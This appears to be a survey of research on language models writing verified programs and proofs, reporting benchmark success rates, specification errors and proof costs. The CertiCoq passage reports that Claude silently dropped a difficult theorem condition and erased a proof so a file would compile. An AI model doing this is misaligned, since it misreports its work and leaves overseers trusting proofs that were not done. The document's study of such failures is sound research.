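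CLEVER, another Lean benchmark from 2025, tests specifications more strictly. For each of 161 problems, the model writes a specification from a description, then has to prove it equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing. The model also has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed the specification half for 3 problems, the program half for 14, and both halves for 1.

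In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with newer models that could search Lean's library and revise their work. Most of the models had an hour per task instead of ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed both halves for 55 problems, GPT-5.4 for 56 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 for 35. Claude's total rose to 59 with an extra run in which it could propose several specifications for a problem.

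Many of the remaining failures came from errors in the CLEVER benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. A common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". The specification then requires every input to satisfy P, rather than setting a rule only for inputs that do, and no correct program can meet it. Two other problems depended on unproven mathematical conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence.

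Four problems had defects that made them impossible whatever specification the model wrote. On 151 of the other 157 (96.2 percent), Claude wrote its own valid specification and proved a program against it. A specification counted as valid if the agents considered it a reasonable reading of the description, and the researchers checked these judgements for Claude. Claude therefore succeeds on 37 percent of problems by the benchmark's rules and 96 percent by this looser standard. Models did nearly as well when they were given the specification. On the 78 problems with a sound reference specification, Claude proved 70 programs and GPT-5.4 proved 72.

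Plain-language descriptions cause more trouble for smaller models. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces NL2VC-60, a set of 60 competitive programming problems whose descriptions average more than 179 words. The model must write the Dafny specification, the code and the proof. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, reached a 90.9 percent success rate after up to ten repairs. GPT-OSS-120B solved nothing from the description alone, even with repairs, but reached 81.8 percent when it was also given the method's signature, which specifies the inputs and outputs.

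These percentages are imprecise because Erfan and colleagues tested the models on only 11 of the 60 problems. Gemma's 90.9 percent is 10 out of 11, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 98 percent. It is also the best result from five settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The rate counts any program that Dafny accepts, and separate tests found several accepted programs whose specifications were too weak to rule out wrong answers.

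### Attempts and working conditions

Researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance *p* of success, *pass@k* would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Real gains are smaller, because some tasks are much harder than others. On AlgoVeri in Dafny, GPT-OSS-120B solved 13.5 percent of the algorithms in an average run. The formula gives about 77 percent after ten runs, but the model reached 28.6 percent, because most of the extra runs went to algorithms that it could hardly ever prove.

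More attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. In Lean, ten runs raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 7.0 to 14.3 percent, above GPT-5.3 Codex's score from one run.

Feedback also matters, though the evidence on how much is mixed. On VERINA, Ye and colleagues raised the proof rate to as much as 20.1 percent with 64 rounds of revision, and revising beat the same number of fresh attempts. Li and Li found the opposite on difficult mathematics, where showing a model its failed proofs often led it to copy them. The software around the model can also change the result. On a small set of Lean tasks, Tan raised one model's rate from 46.2 to 69.2 percent by having it split each proof into smaller goals and revise them separately, instead of repairing the whole file.

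Models had the least help in an August 2026 pilot study using Rocq. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 100 theorems from real projects, including the verified C compiler CompCert. Each model had one attempt per theorem, with no feedback and no way to search the library. Gemma 4 proved 12 theorems, Llama 3.3 proved 8, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite proved 1 and the other three proved none. Three of Rocq's standard automatic tactics, run without any model, proved 7.

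Several of these scores are weak evidence about reasoning. The study limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, and 98 of Qwen 3.5's 100 answers ended before they were complete. DeepSeek's model made syntax errors in 93 of its answers. The models were also proving existing theorems rather than writing programs or specifications. The results are a reasonable estimate of what a small model does in Rocq with one unaided attempt, but a poor guide to what a current agent could do.

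### Models released since summer 2026

Newer models have solved nearly all the tasks in two benchmarks described above. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training for proofs, as an agent that could test individual proof steps in Lean. On VERINA, with the code and specification supplied, it proved 188 of the 189 tasks. The remaining task was false as stated because its specification lacked a precondition, and the agent proved it false. On AlgoVeri, where the model also had to write the program, it completed all 77 tasks.

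The AlgoVeri result counts every program that Lean's checker accepted, so the comparable scores are those from before Zhao and colleagues applied their filter, which were 9.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. The result doesn't show how many of the 77 programs used the requested algorithm.

The budgets also differed. Gemini had 15 rounds of repair, while DeepSeek's model could take up to 10,000 turns with no time limit. If a run ended without a proof, Ganguly and colleagues started another from the saved work. The first run completed 66 of the 77 tasks, and restarts completed the rest. At list prices, each task cost about nine cents on average, including failed runs. A limit of ten cents per task would have reduced the success rate to 68 percent, and a limit of 15 cents to about 80 percent.

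Serbanuta and colleagues, at the company Asymptotic, report a similar improvement on VeriContest. Their tool translates Rust programs and their specifications into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, which cover 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. GPT-5.5 had scored 14 percent, but it worked in Verus and had only one attempt, without running the verifier. Opus could run Lean any number of times within three hours and submit up to 40 proofs for each theorem.

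Two smaller tests help to separate these causes. In the first, Opus 5.5 attempted the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and failed on only one, so moving to Lean was not essential to the high success rate. In the second, several models attempted the same ten theorems under the same rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts and its successor, Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 of 50, so the improvement must come from the model.

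The best current models, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proved all ten theorems at every level of reasoning effort. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna proved none at the two lowest levels and eight at the two highest. Serbanuta and colleagues chose the theorems from those that Opus had already proved, so the sample could not include any beyond current models.

Some of the progress could come from published benchmarks leaking into newer models' training data. VeriContest's Verus proofs became public in May 2026, and on one problem Opus found nearly the same loop invariant as the published proof. The agent did not have that proof in its files, but the model could have been trained on it. Even when the solutions are new, the algorithms are usually familiar. No public Dafny solutions existed for the problems in NL2VC-60, but models may well be able to solve them in Python or C++.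 Sosso and colleagues withheld their CLEVER solutions from public release to keep them out of training data.

### From a success rate to proof overhead

A high success rate limits how large the success loss can be. Suppose a model produces an accepted program and proof for a share *v* of tasks, and could solve a share *c* of the same tasks on the same budget without proofs. The success loss is at most 1 − *v*, because it includes only tasks that fail once a proof is required. It is at least *c* − *v*, because at most a share *v* of tasks succeeds both ways.

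At a rate of 90 percent, the success loss is therefore at most 10 percentage points, however good the model is without proofs. A rate of 40 percent limits the loss much less tightly. If the model could program 90 percent of the tasks without proofs, the loss is between 50 and 60 points. If it could program only 45 percent of them, the loss could be as small as 5 points or as large as 45. AlgoVeri reports a rate of 40.3 percent but no rate without proofs, so either case is possible. SWE-Proof makes this comparison for repairs to real software by testing the same model with and without a verifier.

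These limits assume that accepted programs do the job, but many do not. For example, the specification may be weak, or the program may be too slow, as were most of the verified programs that Breen and colleagues ran against the original tests. The true success loss can then be larger than 1 − *v*.

A success rate is even less useful for estimating the effort ratio. If every attempt cost the same, a 40 percent rate would mean paying for 2.5 attempts per accepted program, and a 90 percent rate would mean paying for 1.1. In practice, failures often cost more because the model keeps trying until it reaches a limit. Across Ganguly and colleagues' eight benchmarks, which include mathematics, unsolved tasks made up 6 percent of the total but accounted for 27 percent of the spending.

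Most of these rates exclude the work of writing specifications, which can be considerable. Erfan and colleagues spent about 350 hours, or nearly six hours per program, writing the 60 reference programs for NL2VC-60 with their specifications and proofs.

A success rate for short functions doesn't apply to large programs. If a project needed 20 verified functions, and each succeeded independently 90 percent of the time, all 20 would succeed in only 12 percent of projects. At 40 percent per function, almost no project would have all 20 succeed. Real projects allow more attempts, but their proofs also depend on one another. When Tan tried a Lean system on tasks from the verification of a real cryptography library, the early results were weak.

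## The same tasks with and without proofs

SWE-Proof, which Ma and colleagues released in September 2026, provides the paired runs needed to estimate how much requiring proofs lowers the success rate. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same 500 software issues under three conditions: without proofs, with a specification and proof it wrote itself, and with a specification it was given.

The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half involve Django, a web framework. The model reads a report of the problem, explores the project's code and submits a *patch*, a set of edits to that code. Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue. Most of the fixes are small. The reference patches, written by the projects' developers, add a median of four lines and remove two.

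### Turning an issue into a proof task

Verifying an entire project would be impractical, so Ma and colleagues modelled only the functions that each fix changes. They wrote separate models for three verifiers. Nagini checks Python functions with added preconditions and postconditions, and Velvet is a small programming language inside Lean. Both rely on SMT solvers. The third is Lean itself, with ordinary proofs.

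One issue concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library, which cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the smallest box that contains every point. The corrected code gets its points from an existing function that the patch doesn't change. The proof relies on an *axiom*, a statement accepted without proof, that this function returns all the points in their original order when set to keep everything. The Lean implementation goes through the points and widens the box where necessary, and the proof shows that the final box meets the specification.

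Language models built these tasks with access to the reference patch and the hidden tests. Each task had to pass 13 checks, which established among other things that:

- The verifier accepts the corrected implementation and rejects a version with the original bug.
- The verifier rejects at least 80 percent of the versions that differ from the corrected one by a single small change.
- The corrected implementation and the real patched function agree on a large set of generated inputs, usually at least 100,000. For Velvet and Lean, this check runs a Python translation of the implementation.
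- Test programs that call the real, unchanged functions find no input that violates an axiom.
- Other language models, instructed to attack the task, cannot find a wrong program that the specification accepts, an unjustified step between the implementation and the patch, or a way to work out the fix from the specification.

Tasks that failed a check were revised until all 500 passed for all three verifiers. The finished files, which hold the specification, axioms, implementation and proof, have a median length of 100 lines in Velvet, 107 in Lean and 151 in Nagini.

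The checks support the claim that a patch resolves the issue if it behaves the same way as an implementation that meets the specification. The verifier proves only that the implementation meets the specification, assuming the axioms. Tests and the judgement of language models have to establish the rest.

### Success on small fixes

The table shows how many of the 500 issues Opus 4.8 resolved. Ranges show the lowest and highest results across the three verifiers. For the right-hand column, the patch had to pass the hidden tests, the verifier had to accept the model's implementation, and at least two of three language-model judges had to agree that the implementation matched the patch.

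| What the model worked from | Passed the tests | Passed the tests, with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | – |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% | – |
| The issue and its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| The issue, the location and its own specification | – | 89.6–92.0% |
| The issue and a supplied specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

The unaided rate is a reasonable baseline, although the agent had few tools beyond a command line. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 percent on the same benchmark at its release, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode*.

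When the model had to write its own specification and proof, its success rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 0.4 points higher than without them. Ma and colleagues also compare results issue by issue, using runs in which the model was told to write a specification and proof but was judged only on its patch. The model resolved 21 issues, or 4.2 percent of the total, only when it was not told to do the proof work. It resolved 17 others only when it was, which offset most of the loss.

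Much of that loss is probably due to chance. Opus 4.8 doesn't always resolve the same issues when it repeats a test. Judging from its four unaided runs, any two such runs would each resolve about 15 issues that the other missed. The proof work therefore added perhaps six losses beyond those expected from repetition alone.

The effect was probably small because the model usually fixed the issue first and worked on the proof afterwards. Under Nagini, the verifier accepted an implementation before the model's first edit to the project in only 24 percent of runs. A proof written that late mostly confirms a fix the model has already chosen. In the three complete runs that Ma and colleagues print, the verifier's rejections also contained no information about the bug. The verifier rejected three submissions, each time because the model had broken a rule of the specification language.

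Supplying a specification raised the success rate with a proof to about 94 percent, but the specification also revealed which functions to change. It is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing that location. A model told only the location succeeded 88.2 percent of the time in the main results, but an appendix reports an average of 92.3 percent over four runs. The rest of the specification therefore added about 7 points by the first figure and 4 by the second. For fixes spread over several files, the appendix attributes the entire 20-point gain to the location.

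The gain also appeared without formal logic. As a control, the model received the requirements in structured English, with no verifier. It passed the hidden tests on 97.8 percent of issues, more than with any of the formal specifications. Precise requirements helped a great deal, whether or not the model had to prove anything.

Some of that knowledge would not be available in practice, because the models that wrote the specifications had seen the hidden tests. In one issue for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reporter noted that a list of probability thresholds can begin with a value above 1 and proposed capping the values at 1. The developers instead changed the first value to infinity. The tests require that change, which the specification reveals, so a model that follows only the report fails. Ma and colleagues permitted such disclosures in 11 to 37 issues, depending on the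 verifier, and treat the results with supplied specifications as an upper bound.

Faulty tests may have inflated the gain further, because a specification fitted to the tests can show the model which of several correct fixes they accept. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 percent of issues that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 issues, more than the 75 that Opus 4.8 failed unaided.

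### Larger fixes

Requiring proofs lowered the success rate much more on harder issues. Ma and colleagues also built proof tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the reference patch changes an average of 146 lines in 3.4 files, compared with 14 lines in 1.25 files for SWE-bench Verified. They tested Opus 4.8 on 242 of these issues.

| What the model worked from | Passed the tests | Passed the tests, with a proof |
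|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 61.2% | – |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 61.2% | – |
| The issue and its own specification | 49.2–50.8% | 47.9–50.0% |
| The issue and a supplied specification | 55.8–59.9% | 55.0–58.7% |

The model's resolution rate was 11 to 13 percentage points lower with its own specification and a proof than unaided. With a correct specification, the rate was still 2.5 to 6 points lower. These figures come from single runs on a fairly small set of issues, so each could be off by several points, but the drop with self-written specifications appears under all three verifiers.

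Proving probably did not cause the low rate. The rate was about as low when only the tests counted, and it was 50.8 percent when the model wrote requirements in structured English that no verifier checked. In each case the model had to write a specification. Ma and colleagues suggest that a specification of the core behaviour makes the model focus more on one part of a large edit and less on the others. When they supplied English requirements that covered more of the surrounding behaviour, the model passed the tests on 73.1 percent of issues.

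Requiring proofs barely reduced the model's successes on SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes fit in one function. On fixes ten times larger, the same model under the same rules lost about a fifth of its successes, so how well the results apply to other work may depend on the size of the fixes.

### Tokens, time and money

Ma and colleagues report detailed costs for Nagini on the 500 smaller issues. The table combines input and output tokens, and the figures per resolved issue include failed attempts.

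| What the model worked from | Tokens per issue | Tokens per resolved issue | Seconds per issue | Seconds per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 204,000 | 240,000 | 289 | 340 |
| The issue and the location | 143,000 | 155,000 | 231 | 251 |
| Own specification, only tests count | 446,000 | 526,000 | 421 | 497 |
| Own specification, proof required | 446,000 | 526,000 | 419 | 494 |
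| Supplied specification, only tests count | 383,000 | 397,000 | 367 | 381 |
| Supplied specification, proof required | 361,000 | 375,000 | 314 | 327 |

A model that writes its own specification and proof uses 2.2 times as many tokens as it does without them, both per issue and per resolved issue. It takes about 1.45 times as long. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt costs about $1.10 without a proof and $2.40 with one, and a resolved issue costs $1.30 without a proof and $2.83 with one.

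When the model is given a specification, the ratio falls to 1.8 in tokens per issue and 1.6 per resolved issue, because the model fails less often. Part of that saving comes from not having to find the right function. If the baseline model is also given the function's location but writes no proof, the ratio is about 2.5 per issue and 2.4 per resolved issue, which is a fairer estimate of what the formal work adds.

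Requiring the proof added almost nothing to the cost, since the model used the verifier anyway when it had one. Most of the extra tokens were input, because the agent's whole history goes back into the model at every step, and the model took 26 steps per issue instead of 16 when it wrote its own specification and proof. Ma and colleagues did not use prompt caching, which makes repeated input cheaper, so the dollar figures are higher than a user with caching would pay. The times are less reliable than the token counts, because twelve runs shared a machine and its load varied.

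The ratio also depends on the verifier. When the model knew the location and wrote its own specification, it called Lean 2.1 times per issue, and Lean accepted 60 percent of the calls. It called Velvet 8.9 times per issue, and Velvet accepted 17 percent. The model eventually produced an accepted proof for every issue under all three verifiers, so the difference was in the amount of work required. Across all recorded runs, those with Velvet averaged about 665,000 input tokens per issue and those with Lean 368,000. These averages appear to include a second model, since the appendix refers to "both models", but Ma and colleagues report success rates only for Opus 4.8. The ratio for a weaker or newer model is therefore unknown.

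None of these figures include the cost of producing the supplied specifications. Separate runs, in which Opus 4.8 wrote only a specification and a small program that satisfied it, give a rough estimate. Each run cost about $1.87, and about half of the specifications passed an audit, so an acceptable one cost about $3.80, excluding the audit. Adding that to the $1.94 for a fix with a supplied specification would bring the effort ratio to about 5. This estimate is optimistic, because the model's specification failed the audit in all four runs for 139 of the 500 issues.

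Ma and colleagues also did not test a model that used another 240,000 tokens per issue to write its own tests or review its patch, so it is unclear whether the extra tokens could have helped more there.

### Errors that the hidden tests miss

Success rates based on hidden tests overstate how many patches are right. Ma and colleagues had a language model search for errors in every unaided patch that passed. The model was given the issue, the hidden tests and SWE-Proof's formal specification. To show that a patch was wrong, it had to produce a concrete case that failed with the patch being checked and passed with the reference patch. If the search was inconclusive, the patch still counted as passing.

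After the audit, the unaided success rate fell from 85.0 to 58.2 percent of the 500 issues. The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 patches that had passed the tests, or about 32 percent. Ma and colleagues understate this share because they describe the 26.8-point drop as a percentage of the passing patches. On the larger fixes of SWE-bench Pro, the audit lowered the success rate from 61.2 to 17.4 percent.

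The 58.2 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. According to one passage in the appendix, nobody had yet run this audit on the unaided patches, but the results and the list of completed runs both include it. The figure is plausible because the same kind of audit also overturned 32 percent of the passing patches (135 of 421) when the model wrote its own requirements in English.

The 58.2 percent is not comparable with the 84 to 85 percent for patches with proofs, because Ma and colleagues did not run this audit on any patch with an accepted proof. The two figures therefore do not show that proofs prevent most of these errors. Patches with proofs only had to match a program that met the model's own specification. If that specification does not cover the behaviour in question, the proof does not rule out the error.

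The audit covered both sides of a comparison only for requirements in English. Supplying these requirements raised the audited success rate from 58.2 to 80.0 percent on the smaller fixes and from 17.4 to 31.4 percent on the larger ones. These are large improvements without any proof, although Ma and colleagues conclude that a structured English specification "confers none of the improvement that a formal one does". A proof against a correct formal specification may well prevent more errors, but showing that would require the same audit of patches with such proofs.

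### Specifications that leave out required behaviour

Whether a proof says anything about the issue depends on the specification, so Ma and colleagues tested specification writing by itself. Opus 4.8 received an issue and the project, and wrote a specification and a program that satisfied it. Three language-model judges then examined the result. They could run programs through the verifier and test axioms against the real code, and a specification passed if most of them accepted it on all five of these points:

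- Its axioms are true of the unchanged code.
- Its preconditions allow every input that the corrected code should handle.
- Correct behaviour satisfies it.
- It rejects faulty versions of the functions it describes.
- It is *faithful*, meaning that it covers all the behaviour the issue calls for.

| Result of the audit | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on all five points | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
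| Not faithful | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Excluded correct behaviour | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |

The other three problems each affected at most 5.6 percent of specifications. In four repeated runs with Nagini, 95 percent of the rejected specifications were unfaithful, and more than half had no other fault. The model had almost no trouble with the proofs, and in each of those runs Nagini accepted its program for at least 499 of the 500 issues.

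A Django issue shows how a wrong fix can have a valid proof. A web form crashed if a user entered an enormous year, because the code handled ordinary invalid dates but not the overflow error that such a year causes. The model extended the existing error handler to cover both. Its specification allowed either a valid date or a fallback, and Nagini accepted the program on the first attempt. But the patch failed the hidden tests. After an overflow, it returned text that still contained the enormous year, whereas the developers' fix returns "0-0-0", which the form then rejects as invalid. Both fixes satisfied the model's specification because it did not describe the returned text. SWE-Proof's specification treats overflow as a separate case and requires "0-0-0".

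The specifications that accompanied the fixes were worse than those from the specification-only runs. In four runs with Nagini, Opus 4.8 had to write a specification, a proof and a patch. A stronger model audited all 2,000 specifications from these runs and rejected 63.6 percent of them, including 58 percent of those whose patches passed the hidden tests.

This greatly weakens the claim that requiring proofs does not reduce success. The rate of about 85 percent holds for a proof gate that accepts any specification the model proposes, as long as the proof is valid and the patch matches. The model both resolved the issue and wrote a specification that passed the audit in only 711 of the 2,000 attempts, or 36 percent. The same calculation gives about 47 percent for Velvet and 44 percent for Lean. A gate that required faithful specifications would therefore have reduced the success rate by 38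 to 49 points from the unaided rate of 85 percent.

That estimate may be too pessimistic. The prompt for these runs explicitly allowed specifications that were not exhaustive, and more specifications passed in the specification-only runs, where the prompt asked for a strong one. Many of the patches with weak specifications may be correct, but a strict gate would reject them because the proof would not cover everything the issue requires.

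The judges may also have been too strict in places. In the specification-only runs, they saw the reference fix but the model did not, so they could fault its specifications for missing details that the issue never mentioned. Still, their verdicts correlated with whether patches worked. When a specification written alongside a patch passed the later audit, the patch failed the hidden tests only 2 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the specification failed the audit. Difficult issues could lead to both bad specifications and bad patches, so this does not prove that better specifications would produce better fixes, but it suggests that auditing specifications helps identify patches that need a closer look.

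### From the proved program to the patch

Even with a faithful specification, the proof covers a separate program that models the changed code, rather than the patch the project runs. In the Django example, the program that Nagini checked returned a pair of numbers, while the real function returns text. Three language models judged whether the program and the patch behaved alike, given both pieces of code, the issue and the specification. Across 11 runs, they rejected 24 of 4,987 submissions, or 0.5 percent.

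Such a low rate could mean that the model translates reliably or that the judges are lenient. The same judges seem to have been lenient on a related question. When the model wrote its own specification, they were also supposed to check that it was faithful to the issue. They accepted more than 99 percent of those submissions, but the later audit rejected 58 percent of the specifications behind resolved issues. The auditors could run programs through the verifier, while the judges could only read. Ma and colleagues do not report how often the judges would catch a deliberate mismatch between a program and a patch.

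The proofs also rely on axioms that could be false. SWE-Proof's own specifications for the 500 tasks needed 264 axioms in Nagini and three in Lean. Test programs compared these axioms with the real code millions of times and found no violation in any accepted task, but an untested input could still violate one. The model's own axioms went through no such testing before its proofs counted, and the later audit judged that about 7.5 percent of its Nagini specifications relied on a false axiom.

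The supplied specifications differ in strength. For example, one Django fix clears the identifier of an object in memory after the program deletes that object from the database. The Nagini specification for this fix allows one deletion command and no other database access. The Velvet and Lean specifications do not limit the number of database operations, so they would accept a slower program that made an unnecessary query. SWE-Proof's only check on how fast the patches run is a few hidden tests that count database queries.

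A model could make its proof easier by deleting difficult requirements from the specification it receives, but this did not affect the results. Opus 4.8 reworded nearly every specification but kept at least 99.9 percent of the individual requirements in every run. Only one submission in four runs of 500 changed a requirement and still passed.

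## The extra work of writing new programs with proofs

In SWE-Proof, writing a specification and a proof roughly doubled the tokens needed for fixes that mostly changed a few lines. A new program takes more work to verify, because the specification and proof have to cover all of it. The extra work is also harder to measure, because people who build a program with proofs rarely build it again without them.

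### The cost before language models

The best-known figures come from seL4, an operating-system kernel that controls how programs use memory and communicate. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Its proof covers 7,500 of them and is 200,000 lines long, written in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Rocq.

The seL4 team designed and wrote the kernel in about 2.2 person-years and spent about 20 person-years on the proof. Nine of those 20 went into tools, libraries and methods that later projects could reuse, and 11 went into proving seL4. In 2009, the team estimated that proving another kernel in the same way would take six person-years.

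| What counts as proof work | Writing the kernel (person-years) | Proving it (person-years) | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including new tools | 2.2 | 20 | 10 |
| Only the work on seL4 itself | 2.2 | 11 | 6 |
| The team's estimate for another kernel | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The ratio also depends on the baseline. SLOCCount, a tool that estimates effort from program size, predicts that a conventional team would need four person-years for a kernel as large as seL4. A second verified kernel, at eight person-years, would take only twice as much work.

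Some of the proof work replaced debugging. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification revealed another 144. Further proofs about the same kernel took much less work. For example, the team needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that programs can't change data without permission, because it could build on the existing proof.

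People still usually repeat the tenfold figure. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, blames overhead of that size for making programming in languages such as Rocq and Lean "extremely niche".

### A compiler proof in five days

By February 2026, a language model could do much of this work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one step of the CertiCoq compiler preserves a program's result. CertiCoq translates programs from Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly, and this step rewrites them into administrative normal form (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name.

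Experts had already proved the correctness of an alternative step that uses continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function receives an extra argument that determines what happens next. Their proof took several months. Claude finished in about 96 hours over five days, with about 63 hours of activity in its logs.

| Part of the proof | Experts' CPS proof, lines | Claude's ANF proof, lines |
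|---|---|---|
| The step preserves the program's result | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| The choice of new variable names makes no difference | 1,860 | 1,914 |
| The compiler's code matches the mathematical description of the step | 763 | 864 |
| Theorems about whole programs | 428 | 250 |
| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 |

Claude's proof is 47 percent longer. Paraskevopoulou's introduction gives lower counts, about 6,000 lines against 4,200, but the ratio is nearly the same.

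The experts had to invent the method, while Claude had their finished files as a template. The two proofs are so alike that the difference in time is weak evidence of how fast Claude could have produced the experts' proof without them. Claude first tried to complete an abandoned 1,200-line proof and stalled. It succeeded only after Paraskevopoulou told it to start again and follow the experts' proof.

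Claude's proof also covers less than the experts' proof, because it applies only to programs that finish. The experts showed that a program that runs forever still runs forever after compilation. Their method fails for ANF because the ANF transformation can reduce the number of steps a program takes, as Claude showed with a counterexample. Before anyone knew about this problem, Claude had removed the difficult condition from the theorem without saying so. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later theorem needed the condition.

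Claude worked alone for hours at a time, but it received 114 prompts. Many were only instructions to continue or to move to the next lemma. A few contained mathematical ideas for the hardest cases, and one was a warning that a file compiled only because Claude had erased the proof. Paraskevopoulou also corrected two proof commands by hand.

Nobody recorded how many hours the supervision took, so there is no way to calculate an effort ratio for human labour. The cost in money is also unclear, because Claude ran on a flat-rate subscription.

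### Programs written from specifications alone

CertiCoq's code already existed, so Claude only had to write the proof. In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) had models write both the code and the proofs. Djinnlang is a language in which people write only specifications. To ask for the largest number in a list, for example, a programmer states that the result is in the list and that no element is larger. A translator turns this into Dafny definitions with gaps for the code and proofs, and a coding agent fills the gaps until Dafny accepts the file.

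Besides proving that its program meets the specification, as an ordinary proof gate would require, the agent must prove that every valid input has exactly one acceptable output. This prevents the agent from choosing among several behaviours that the specification allows.

Henniger and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on three programs: a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Language models drafted specifications of 70, 81 and 166 lines, and the researchers checked them. Each model proved all 256 obligations in one run per program. The table shows the first accepted versions, before a round of optimisation.

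| Program and model | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, Claude | 303 | 929 | 3.1 | $51 |
| Sudoku, GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 348 | 4.6 | $4.31 |
| Compressor, Claude | 448 | 2,339 | 5.2 | $236 |
| Compressor, GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 206 | 2.9 | $8.87 |
| Interpreter, Claude | 257 | 655 | 2.5 | $73 |
| Interpreter, GPT-6 Astra | 187 | 395 | 2.1 | $3.02 |

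Claude's compressor was expensive largely because the specification required the shortest possible encoding. Most of the $236 went on proving that no encoding was shorter. A weaker specification, which only required decompression to restore the original data, would have made that proof unnecessary.

Claude's three programs cost $1,026, including $666 for optimisation. GPT-6 Astra's cost $47 according to the paper, although the stages add up to $39.50. All these amounts are estimates at list prices, since the researchers used subscriptions. They aren't fully comparable, because most of Claude's estimated cost came from storing text in the prompt cache, a charge that does not appear in GPT-6 Astra's logs.

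The programs also ran at very different speeds. The table gives times in seconds for one workload per program.

| Workload | Claude, first version | Claude, optimised | GPT-6 Astra, first version | GPT-6 Astra, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crashed | 25.63 |
| Interpreting a billion steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

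On the hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimised program was nearly 370 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's. Dafny accepted both because the specification sets no speed requirement. Henniger and colleagues suggest that Claude put more effort into making its programs fast, while GPT-6 Astra finished sooner. They do not know whether GPT-6 Astra would have written an equally fast program if it had spent as long. Part of Claude's higher cost therefore came from optimising the program rather than proving it correct.

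The largest test was Djinnlang's own translator. GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof from 4,088 lines of specification, or 6.7 lines of proof per line of code. This took several days and 1.4 billion tokens, which would have cost about $1,950 at list prices, or 41 cents per line of code. The proof work also exposed four mistakes in drafts of the specification.

Henniger and colleagues did not have either model write the programs without proofs, so their results don't show how much more effort the programs took with proofs, or whether requiring proofs made them slower. The number of proof lines per code line can't replace this comparison, because a model with nothing to prove might write quite different code. The comparison would be fairly simple to run, since test suites for the three programs already exist.

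### Cheaper models and better use of them

Cheap models are well suited to writing proofs, because the verifier rejects bad attempts and only one attempt has to succeed. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* takes advantage of this with VeruSyn, a method for generating training data for Verus. VeruSyn produced 6.9 million verified programs, and the researchers added 4,557 worked examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful proofs. They used this data to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, and tested it on 560 proof tasks from real Rust systems in which the code and specifications were already complete.

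| Model | Attempts per task | Solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen, no repairs | 100 | 39% | $0.17 | $0.44 |
| Trained Qwen, with repairs | up to 600 | 49% | $0.61 | $1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no repairs | 100 | 46% | $8.04 | $17.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with repairs | up to 600 | 54% | $39.24 | $72.67 |

With repairs, the small trained Qwen model solved slightly more tasks than Claude did without them, at a thirteenth of the cost. The saving came from cheaper tokens, since Claude's input tokens cost 50 times as much as Qwen's and its output tokens 75 times as much. When both models had 100 attempts and no repairs, Claude cost 47 times as much, so Qwen evidently did not use fewer tokens.

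Much of Claude's cost came from tasks that it rarely solved. With repairs, Claude cost an average of $104 per task on the tasks from a controller for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of computers, and solved 6 percent of them.

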